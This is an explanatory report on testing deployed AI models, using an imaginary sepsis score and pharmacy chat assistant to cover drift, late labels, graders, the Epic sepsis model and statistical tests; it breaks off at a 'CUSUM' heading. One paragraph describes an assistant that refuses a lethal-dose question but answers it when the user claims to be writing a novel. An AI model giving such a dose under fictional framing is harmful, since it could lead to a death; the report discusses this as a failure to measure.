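# Testing AI models after deployment for performance, robustness, reliability, fairness and safety

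## What is there to test once a model is in use?

Post-deployment testing is the repeated measurement of an AI model while people are using it. Developers usually test a model before release, on data they chose and in conditions they control. Those results may no longer hold once the inputs change, the developer switches to a newer version, or engineers alter the software around the model. Software teams have long monitored running programs for crashes and slow responses, but a model can get worse without either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and non-academic sources, points out that a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines. Testing therefore needs to cover the whole deployed system, including the model and its prompts, tools, servers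 and other software.

An imaginary hospital uses a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, a model uses each inpatient's age, vital signs and blood tests to estimate the chance that the patient will develop sepsis within a day, and nurses get an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. An imaginary online pharmacy has a chat assistant that runs on a large language model and answers customers' questions about orders and medicines. The hospital will eventually learn which patients developed sepsis, but the pharmacy has only free text, so a person or a grader (a model or fixed rule that scores outputs in a person's place) must judge whether each answer was right.

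### Five dimensions

| Dimension | Question | Example measure: risk score | Example measure: chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How often is the output right? | Share of sepsis cases that the score flags in advance | Share of sampled answers that a pharmacist marks correct |
| Robustness | Does quality hold when inputs are unusual or hostile? | Fall in that share when a blood test is missing | Fall in correct answers when customers misspell drug names |
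| Reliability | Does ordinary use bring the same quality every time? | Share of hourly scores that arrive on time | Share of questions that get a correct answer on all of ten tries |
| Fairness | Does the system treat groups of people alike? | Difference between women and men in the share of missed cases | Difference in correct answers between English and Spanish |
| Safety | How often does the system cause harm or risk it? | Patients per month whose treatment came late because staff trusted a low score | Share of answers that recommend a dangerous dose |

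Most of these terms have a counterpart in published standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes much of its wording from international ISO standards. The table's "performance" is close to NIST's "accuracy", which is how close a result is to the true value. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In practice, a reliability test repeats ordinary use and counts failures, whereas a robustness test changes the input or the surroundings and measures the drop in performance. NIST gives no comparable definition of fairness and notes that perceptions of it differ among cultures and applications. NIST is revising the framework,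 so the wording may change.

Safety has the least settled definition of the five. NIST ties it to danger to life, health, property or the environment, which suits the hospital well. Naveed and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour. Under this definition, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose counts as a failure even if the customer never takes the medicine. Most tests of chat assistants have to work this way because testers can't track what each customer does with an answer.

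The dimensions overlap. Suppose a customer claims to be writing a novel and asks what dose of a sedative would kill a character, and the assistant gives the figure even though it refuses the same question when asked directly. This is a robustness failure, because the fictional framing changed the assistant's behaviour, and a safety failure, because the answer could lead to a death. If a misspelled drug name causes the assistant to give a wrong delivery date, that is only a robustness failure. A team that files the sedative case only under robustness may fix the response to that wording and never count the harm, so it makes sense to record such cases under both. Fairness overlaps with performance because testers usually assess it by computing a performance measure separately for each subgroup and comparing the results, though they disagree about which measure to compare.

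### The basic measures

For predictions with two possible outcomes, most performance measures come from a table with four cells. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the hospital in a month and 100 of them develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of patients who develop sepsis that the score flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients who don't develop sepsis that it flags anyway, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. A nurse who gets an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. The share of correct predictions is a poor guide when the illness is rare. Here it is 89%, while a score that never flagged anyone would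 reach 90%.

Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match the rates at which patients actually develop sepsis. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with an estimated risk of about 20% go on to develop it. The table allows a rough check. Of the flagged patients, 47% developed sepsis, so if their average estimated risk was 70%, the score overstates the risk in that group. A fuller check compares estimated and actual rates within narrow bands of estimated risk. Calibration can be poor even when the true and false positive rates look fine, which matters wherever doctors act on the estimated risk as well as the alert.

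### What changes after launch

One source of change is drift in the data. Write X for the inputs (age, temperature, blood values) and Y for the outcome (sepsis or not). P(X) is then the mix of patients who arrive, P(Y) is how common sepsis is, and P(Y|X) is the risk for a patient with given readings. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

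The three standard kinds of drift differ in which factor moves.

In input drift, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a geriatric ward. The average patient is now older, but an 85-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before. The score may still perform worse, because its developers had few such patients to train it on. In real cases P(Y|X) seldom stays exactly the same, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the name "pure" covariate drift for those where it does.

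In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), how sick and healthy patients look, stays the same. It is also called prior probability shift, and *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) calls it target shift. Suppose better infection control halves sepsis cases from 100 to 50 per 1,000 patients. The score still flags 80% of the cases and 10% of everyone else, which makes 40 true alerts and 95 false ones. The positive predictive value drops from 47% to 30%, although the model hasn't changed. The estimated risks are now too high as well, because they reflect the old frequency.

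Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of moving the threshold at which a measurement counts as positive. A new definition of a disease moves the threshold in this way. Suppose the hospital adopts a stricter definition under which only 60 of the 100 patients had sepsis, and the score had flagged 54 of those 60. The true positive rate rises to 90% and the positive predictive value falls to 32%, although the patients and alerts are the same.

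Label shift also changes P(Y|X): a patient with a given fever is less likely to have sepsis once sepsis is rarer. Label shift and concept drift differ in what stays fixed, which affects the repair. If sick patients look the same as before, a team can rescale the estimated risks to the new frequency of sepsis. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* argues that after concept drift the model inevitably needs further training, possibly on new labelled examples. The meaning of "concept drift" also varies between studies, which matters when comparing them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), like many other publications, uses the term for any change in the joint distribution, including input drift.

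Concept drift is the kind of drift most likely to go unnoticed. In the disease-definition example, the inputs do not change, so a monitor that tracks only inputs would miss the drift. Yet Naveed and colleagues found input drift among the properties that teams monitor most often, and concept drift in only two of their 94 sources. Much of the reason is probably that inputs are available immediately, while outcomes come later or never.

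The model itself can also change, as when the vendor of the risk score retrains it on newer records or the company behind the pharmacy's language model replaces it with a new version.

The software around the model can change too. If a hospital laboratory switches its creatinine results (a measure of kidney function) from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a healthy value of 1 becomes 88, and the unchanged model scores healthy patients as if their kidneys were failing. At the pharmacy, an engineer might shorten the assistant's instructions, or its search tool might start to return an outdated leaflet. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic to testing models that carry out tasks with tools, explains that such tests measure the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it prompts and tools. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier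 Anthropic model, first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. The same model scored 95% after staff repaired faults in the tasks and grading and moved to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic does not say how much of the increase came from the repairs and how much from the new harness.

Such faults are hard to trace because they can begin in one part of a system and appear in another. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output. None of their sources monitored all five layers, and only eight monitored four.

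### Four kinds of evidence

A fixed test set is a collection of inputs with agreed answers that a team runs, unchanged, against every version. For the hospital it might be last year's patient records, and for the pharmacy 500 questions with answers that a pharmacist approved. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the score must come from the model, the software, the grader or chance. For the same reason, a fixed set cannot reveal drift. The pharmacy's assistant may still score 94% while customers ask about a medicine released after the team wrote the questions. Anthropic warns that tests can give false confidence when they do not match real usage, and says the agent under test should work roughly as it does in the product. If the test harness still uses the old instructions, the test will not measure the effect of the engineer's edit.

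Scoring samples of live traffic closes part of that gap. The pharmacy might draw 200 conversations a week and have a pharmacist or a grader mark them. The sample reflects what customers currently ask and how the software currently runs. But any problem it reveals has already reached customers, and often there is no agreed answer to mark against. The live score alone also can't show which cause made it change, which is a good reason to keep running the fixed set too. If the live score falls while the fixed score holds steady, the most likely cause is a change in what people ask or in the facts. If both fall, the team should look first at the model and the software.

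A staged release gives a new version to some users while the rest keep the old one. Both groups send inputs over the same weeks, so drift affects both and most of its effect cancels out when they are compared. According to Anthropic, such comparisons measure real outcomes, such as whether users complete their task, but they take days or weeks, need enough traffic, and cover only changes that a team deploys.

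User reports, such as a nurse's incident form or a customer's thumbs-down, can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, though they rarely include an explanation of what went wrong. They are a poor basis for estimating how often problems occur, because they are few, self-selected and skewed towards severe cases. Complaints can also double because the number of customers has doubled, even if the model is no more prone to faults.

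### NIST's survey of the field

The fullest official account of how teams do this work is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 the center held three online workshops with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although an appendix gives a total of over 250.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories, which match this report's five dimensions only loosely.

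| NIST category | What it asks | Nearest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Performance, robustness |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Reliability |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Performance, in part |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Robustness, safety |
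| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and rules? | None directly |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Fairness and safety, in part |

Fairness is not one of the six categories. One attendee's question, about how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events, was placed under large-scale impacts. A team that used the categories as a checklist could easily never test the model separately on each subgroup. Accidental harm has no clear category either. A missed sepsis case with no attacker involved would presumably fall under functionality, alongside much more trivial errors.

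Rao and colleagues mainly found that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" for monitoring are still nascent. Workshop attendees asked for standards, for guidance on what to measure, and for ways to tell when a model has gone stale. These findings come from the organisers' notes of what attendees said, so they show what practitioners find difficult rather than how well any method works. In a later review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings, and nine reported an evaluation in live production. The lack of evaluation partly reflects the choice of sources, because 42 of the 45 were non-academic, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 24 academic sources that presented an approach, eight had evaluated it in live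 production. There is least evidence for generative AI, so the pharmacy has less advice that has been tested to draw on than the hospital. Both may also lack high-quality data with known right answers, another barrier raised in the workshops. Without such data, a team cannot fill in even the four cells of the sepsis table.

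## How is performance measured when the right answers arrive late or never?

A label is the correct answer or true outcome that a team compares with a model's output. To fill in the sepsis table, the hospital has to match every patient's score with a label, and for some models labels take weeks to arrive. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed models that predict complications within 30 days of surgery at US veterans' hospitals. The data ran to the end of 2023, but the study left out operations from the last three months of that year to allow time for the outcomes. A team monitoring a live model cares most about those latest months. Scoring the model early would introduce errors, because a flagged patient who will return to hospital on day 25 still counts as a false alert on day 10.

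Other labels never arrive. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, checked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and noted that their count might omit patients readmitted to a different hospital. Sepsis-3, a common research definition of sepsis, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and researchers using hospital records infer the suspicion from cultures and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If the score and the doctors both miss a patient with sepsis, the table wrongly counts that patient among the 810 whom the score was right not to flag. The pharmacy gets no labels unless someone reads the answers.

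Even a complete label can give the wrong time for an event. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. An alert four hours before that onset would therefore count as early, even though it came three hours after a typical clinician in the survey would have acted.

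### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Suppose the nurses act on all 170 alerts in the sepsis table, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 30 of the 80 flagged patients who would have developed it. The records then contain 50 cases among the 170 flagged patients, so the positive predictive value drops from 47% to 29%. The true positive rate drops from 80% to 71%, because the records contain only 70 cases overall. Both measures fall even though the score ranks patients as well as before and its alerts helped prevent illness. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatment a confounding medical intervention.

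The bias can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have received neither. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alert can lead to a recorded case of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured.

Retraining a model on such records can reproduce the distortion. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation, based on intensive-care data, in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair both those models and others. One plausible cause is that a retrained model associates alarming readings with good outcomes, when those patients did well because an earlier alert got them treated.

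The cleanest remedy is to compute scores without showing them to anyone, so that they can't affect care, but this isn't always possible. The hospitals that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off for a test, so the researchers compared sepsis rates before and after the new model arrived. They found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could also stay the same if alerts prevented some cases and prompted the diagnosis of about as many others.

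### Drift in the inputs

Since inputs arrive at once, many teams watch those while they wait. A common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which has a long history in credit scoring. The team divides an input into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now, *a*, with the share in a reference period, *e*:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and every change adds to it. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as a small change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. Here is the calculation for patients' ages after the hospital opens its geriatric ward.

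| Age | Share before | Share after | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| 50 to 74 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 45% | 0.203 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |

This is a large drift by the usual convention, but it may do no harm. If the score still flags 80% of sepsis cases and 10% of other patients on the new ward, its positive predictive value would rise if sepsis is more common among older patients. The drift formula doesn't include errors, and it gives the same result whether the model depends heavily on age or ignores it.

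The index can also miss real harm. When the hospital adopted its stricter definition of sepsis, for example, the PSI of every input would have stayed at zero. A high PSI is a good reason to collect labels, starting with the patients whose share has grown, but it can't replace the labels.

### The model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its risk estimates can be used to estimate its accuracy before outcomes are known. If the estimated risks of the 170 flagged patients average 47%, about 80 of them should develop sepsis, so the hospital can estimate the positive predictive value at 47%. The sum of the unflagged patients' risks gives the expected number of missed cases.

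This works as long as the calibration holds on current patients. It can hold under pure input drift if the estimates were right for each kind of patient, not just on average. Concept drift breaks the calibration because the stricter definition does not change the estimated risks, so the method would still report 47% when the true figure was 32%.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to monitoring without any labels. Such methods can limit false alarms only by assuming something about the model's calibration, and that assumption is difficult to validate. A team needs labels to check calibration, but it uses these methods because it lacks labels.

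Some models don't output probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that a score of 60 from the commercial model they tested does not mean a 60% risk. A language model assigns probabilities to words, so if the pharmacy's search tool returns an outdated leaflet, the assistant may copy the wrong dose while giving every word a probability close to 1.

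### What users report

Users sometimes notice that a tool is failing before monitoring detects the problem, as Davis and colleagues observed in 2022. Nurses can compare an alert with the patient in front of them. The pharmacy's customers are less able to recognize a wrong answer, since most of them asked because they didn't know the right one.

A thumbs-up rate is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy because customers miss some errors and few of them leave ratings. Suppose a pharmacy's AI model gives customers 10,000 answers, 1,600 of them wrong, and customers notice half of the errors. If 10% of those who notice an error click thumbs-down and 2% of everyone else click thumbs-up, the pharmacy gets 80 bad ratings and 184 good ones, an approval rate of 70%. If a new version writes more smoothly and customers notice only a quarter of the same errors, approval rises to 83% with no improvement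 in accuracy. Ratings are still useful for finding conversations that a pharmacist should read.

### Graders and their correction

A grader can mark every answer the assistant gives. If it marks 20,000 answers and passes 90%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is only about 0.2 percentage points. But that small error applies only to the grader's pass rate, and a pharmacist may judge the answers differently.

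To find out, the pharmacy draws 400 of the answers at random and has people check them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 82% | 8% | 90% |
| Grader fails | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Total | 84% | 16% | 100% |

The grader is too lenient on 8% of the answers and too harsh on 2%, so it overstates the pass rate by 6 points. Prediction-powered inference uses the checked answers to remove that error from the grader's overall figure. Write *g* for the grader's score and *h* for the human label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With *N* answers in all and *n* checked ones, the estimate is:

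estimate = (1/N) Σ g + (1/n) Σ (h − g)

The first sum runs over all 20,000 answers and the second over the 400. Here that gives 90% + (84% − 90%) = 84%.

The human labels alone also give 84%, because the grader happened to pass the same share of the 400 as of all the answers. The sample could easily have been harder by chance, with the grader passing 88% of it and people passing 82%. The human labels alone would then give 82%. The corrected estimate would still be 84%, or 90% + (82% − 88%), because it uses the grader's marks on the other answers to adjust for the harder sample.

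How much this helps depends on how often the grader and the people disagree. The difference *h* − *g* is −1 for 8% of the checked answers, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error of the estimate is:

√(0.0964/400 + 0.09/20,000) = 1.6 percentage points

The standard error for the human labels alone is √(0.84 × 0.16/400), or 1.8 points. Grading the 20,000 answers therefore improves precision as much as about 150 more human checks would. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 answers that people checked, so grading 200,000 answers instead of 20,000 would hardly reduce it. A better grader, one that was too lenient on only 1.5% of answers and too harsh on 0.5%, would reduce the standard error to about 0.75 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take roughly 2,400 of them.

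A poor grader can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the grader's scores by an adjustable weight in both sums. With a weight of 0, the grader has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the pharmacy's case, the best weight is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as the team sets the weight from earlier data. The team could therefore even use the deployed model to grade its own outputs.

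The guarantee holds only if the 400 answers checked by humans are a random sample of the same traffic. If staff check only answers that drew complaints, they measure the grader's error only on those answers. Rare harms need a different sample, because a random 400 would contain few or none. The method also assumes the human labels are correct, so if the pharmacists are too lenient, the estimate will be too high.

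An update to the grader makes the old correction invalid. Suppose its vendor releases a stricter version that passes 86% of the same 20,000 answers. A team that keeps subtracting 6 points will report 80% and start looking for a fault in an assistant that hasn't changed. If the team has kept the 400 answers with their human labels, it can easily recalculate the correction by running the new grader on them. If the grader passes, say, 86% where people passed 84%, the team subtracts 2 points instead. It needs new human labels for next month's traffic even if the grader stays the same, because customers may be asking about medicines on which the grader makes different mistakes.

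### The Epic sepsis model

Nearly all of these difficulties have arisen with one sepsis model, which Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores every inpatient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a true positive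 rate of 33%. About 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic's own evaluation had been more favourable. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But he considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

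In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed that the choice of time matters a great deal. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time with an earlier cut-off.

| Predictions counted | AUC | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
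| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model that uses such orders as inputs can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model less data, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Still, an AUC of 0.47 means the model gave doctors essentially no information they hadn't already acted on.

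The pandemic then showed how little a team can know while labels are missing. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted alerts at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The nurses' complaints prompted Michigan's pause, though later papers, including the one by Davis and colleagues on veterans' hospitals, mention the pause together with the 43% rise.

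It is unclear whether the extra alerts were false. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. The alert count can't confirm this, because the researchers who counted the alerts did not evaluate accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. That could explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but losing healthy patients can't by itself raise the total number of alerts. Although the share of patients with alerts more than doubled, the PSI for the split between patients with and without an alert is about 0.10, the bottom of the moderate range, so a PSI monitor might not have given a clear alarm.

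In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. The validation by Wong, Currey and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did the same at Tufts Medicine for *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The table uses Sepsis-3 labels throughout. Each team chose its own alert threshold, which affects the last column.

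| Evaluation of version 2 | Conditions | AUC per hospital stay | AUC per prediction | Positive predictive value per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Alerts shown, tuned locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (next 12 hours) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Silent, tuned locally | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Silent, not tuned | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 15% |

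The new version is clearly better. It beat the original at all four health systems in the first row, where the original reached only 0.65 to 0.84 per stay. Leakage also seems to have shrunk. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall, though it dropped to 0.75 when they used the first lactate test as the cutoff.

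The per-stay figures still overstate the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues explain that, for a patient with sepsis, the usual method takes the highest score shortly before onset and ignores false alerts from earlier in the stay, which nurses still see. When each alert was counted, the Tufts data had about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when counting by stay. The gap was much smaller at the other hospitals, perhaps partly because of local tuning.

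Measured performance also depends on how the label is defined, even when the model and patients stay the same. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital also can't simply use another's threshold, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare.

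Michigan's 60% true positive rate leaves out some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the true positive rate from 60% to about 42%, although an alert could have given little warning for patients who already met the criteria on arrival.

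## How can a real decline be told from chance?

Suppose the pharmacy marks 150 of its assistant's answers and finds 84% of them correct. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/150), or 3.0 percentage points. A measured share usually lies within two standard errors of the true one, so the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 90%. If only 80% of the next 150 answers are correct, the assistant may have got worse, or the sample may have happened to contain harder questions.

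### How many items a comparison needs

Before comparing two runs, a team chooses two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, conventionally 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a decline of a given size if it is real, conventionally 80%. These choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. If each run uses fresh items, detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂* takes this many items per run:

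n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 85% to 82%, that is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1476)/0.03², or about 2,400.

A fixed test set does better, because a question that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one too, and most of that difficulty cancels out. Suppose the new version loses 6% of the items (negative flips) and gains 3%. Score each item −1 if lost, +1 if gained and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the team needs:

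n = 7.85 × 0.0891/0.03² ≈ 780

The saving from pairing depends on how much the two versions agree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of test items required by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that users may end up with too few items if they take the sample size for independent groups that several popular calculators give and multiply it by a standard correction for pairing. In one example, this produced 515 items when the right number was 1,028.

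The statistician Quinn McNemar published the usual test for paired results in 1947. Here it is applied to the pharmacy's 500 fixed questions, with the same 6% lost and 3% gained.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 395 | 30 | 425 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

McNemar's test ignores the 455 questions on which the versions agree. If neither version is better, each of the other 45 is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between losses and gains, divided by their sum:

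(30 − 15)²/(30 + 15) = 5.0

Without a real difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the result is significant. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version that tests only for declines. It calculates the chance of getting at least 30 losses in 45 coin tosses, which is 1.8%. An unpaired test of the same scores, 85% and 82%, would not be significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time. The pharmacy was still a little lucky to detect this decline, because with 500 questions instead of 780 it had only about a 61% chance of doing so.

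These calculations also assume that each question provides separate evidence. If ten questions depend on the same leaflet and it is outdated, all ten answers can be wrong. Kotawala looked at the top ten models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala adjusted for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects.

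### Randomness between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It usually picks words partly at random, and developers set the degree of randomness with a parameter called temperature. Even at temperature zero, answers can differ because tiny rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing.

Kübler and colleagues ran a small Llama model on 25,282 benchmark questions and then repeated the identical command. The score flipped on 1.3% of the questions. Switching to other hardware or serving software, which in theory makes no difference, flipped up to 2.8%. The exact test flagged none of these reruns, because losses and gains roughly balanced. The researchers also tried compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to run. One flipped 8.7% of the scores with no fall in accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8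 points of accuracy, which the test flagged as very unlikely to be chance. The imbalance between losses and gains is therefore the sign of a real decline, rather than the number of flips.

They also flagged a fall of only 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence for this fall is weaker. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and raised a flag if any of the three results was significant at the 5% level, which only guarantees a false-alarm rate below 15%. For this model, only two of the three results were significant.

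Agents vary more, because an early difference in wording can lead to a different first step and then to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at temperature zero. At the median level of randomness, detecting a 2-point change takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point change takes 36.

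Extra runs reduce only one part of the error. For *N* questions with *T* runs each, the squared standard error is:

(variance between questions + variance between runs/T)/N

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) suggests at least five runs. Suppose 0.04 of the pharmacy's total variance of 0.134 comes from randomness between runs. Asking 150 questions five times each would then lower the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.6, while asking 750 different questions once each, at about the same cost, would lower it to 1.3. Repeating questions is more useful when a team compares two versions on the same questions, because most of the variance between questions then cancels out.

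### Repeated looks

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds modest, but it applies to each test. If the pharmacy runs an independent test every week and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

Suppose a pharmacy tests one measure of an AI model's performance each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. Even if the model never gets worse, the pharmacy can expect an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If it tracks five measures in each of eight subgroups, it runs 40 tests a week. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is then up to 87%, and the pharmacy can expect about 104 a year. Measures overlap, so the alarms would tend to arrive in clusters, but the average stays the same. Staff who investigate an average of two false alarms a week will probably stop taking them seriously.

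The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 2,080 tests a year, that leaves 0.0024% for each, and the paired comparison above needs about 2,500 items instead of 780. Testers need fewer items if they choose in advance a few measures that can trigger an alarm, and treat a surprising result in any other measure as a lead to check on next week's data.

Chance can also affect the baseline. If the launch run happened to score 2 points above the system's true level, every later week will tend to look like a decline. Running the baseline several times reduces this risk.

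Many teams add each week's results to a running total and test the total. These checks aren't independent because they share data, but false alarms still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a constant process and applied an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate. The error rate held for a single check but soon rose well above 10% when they checked continuously. Bonferroni-style corrections controlled the error rate only by making the bound much less sensitive, because they don't account for the data that successive checks share.

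### CUSUM

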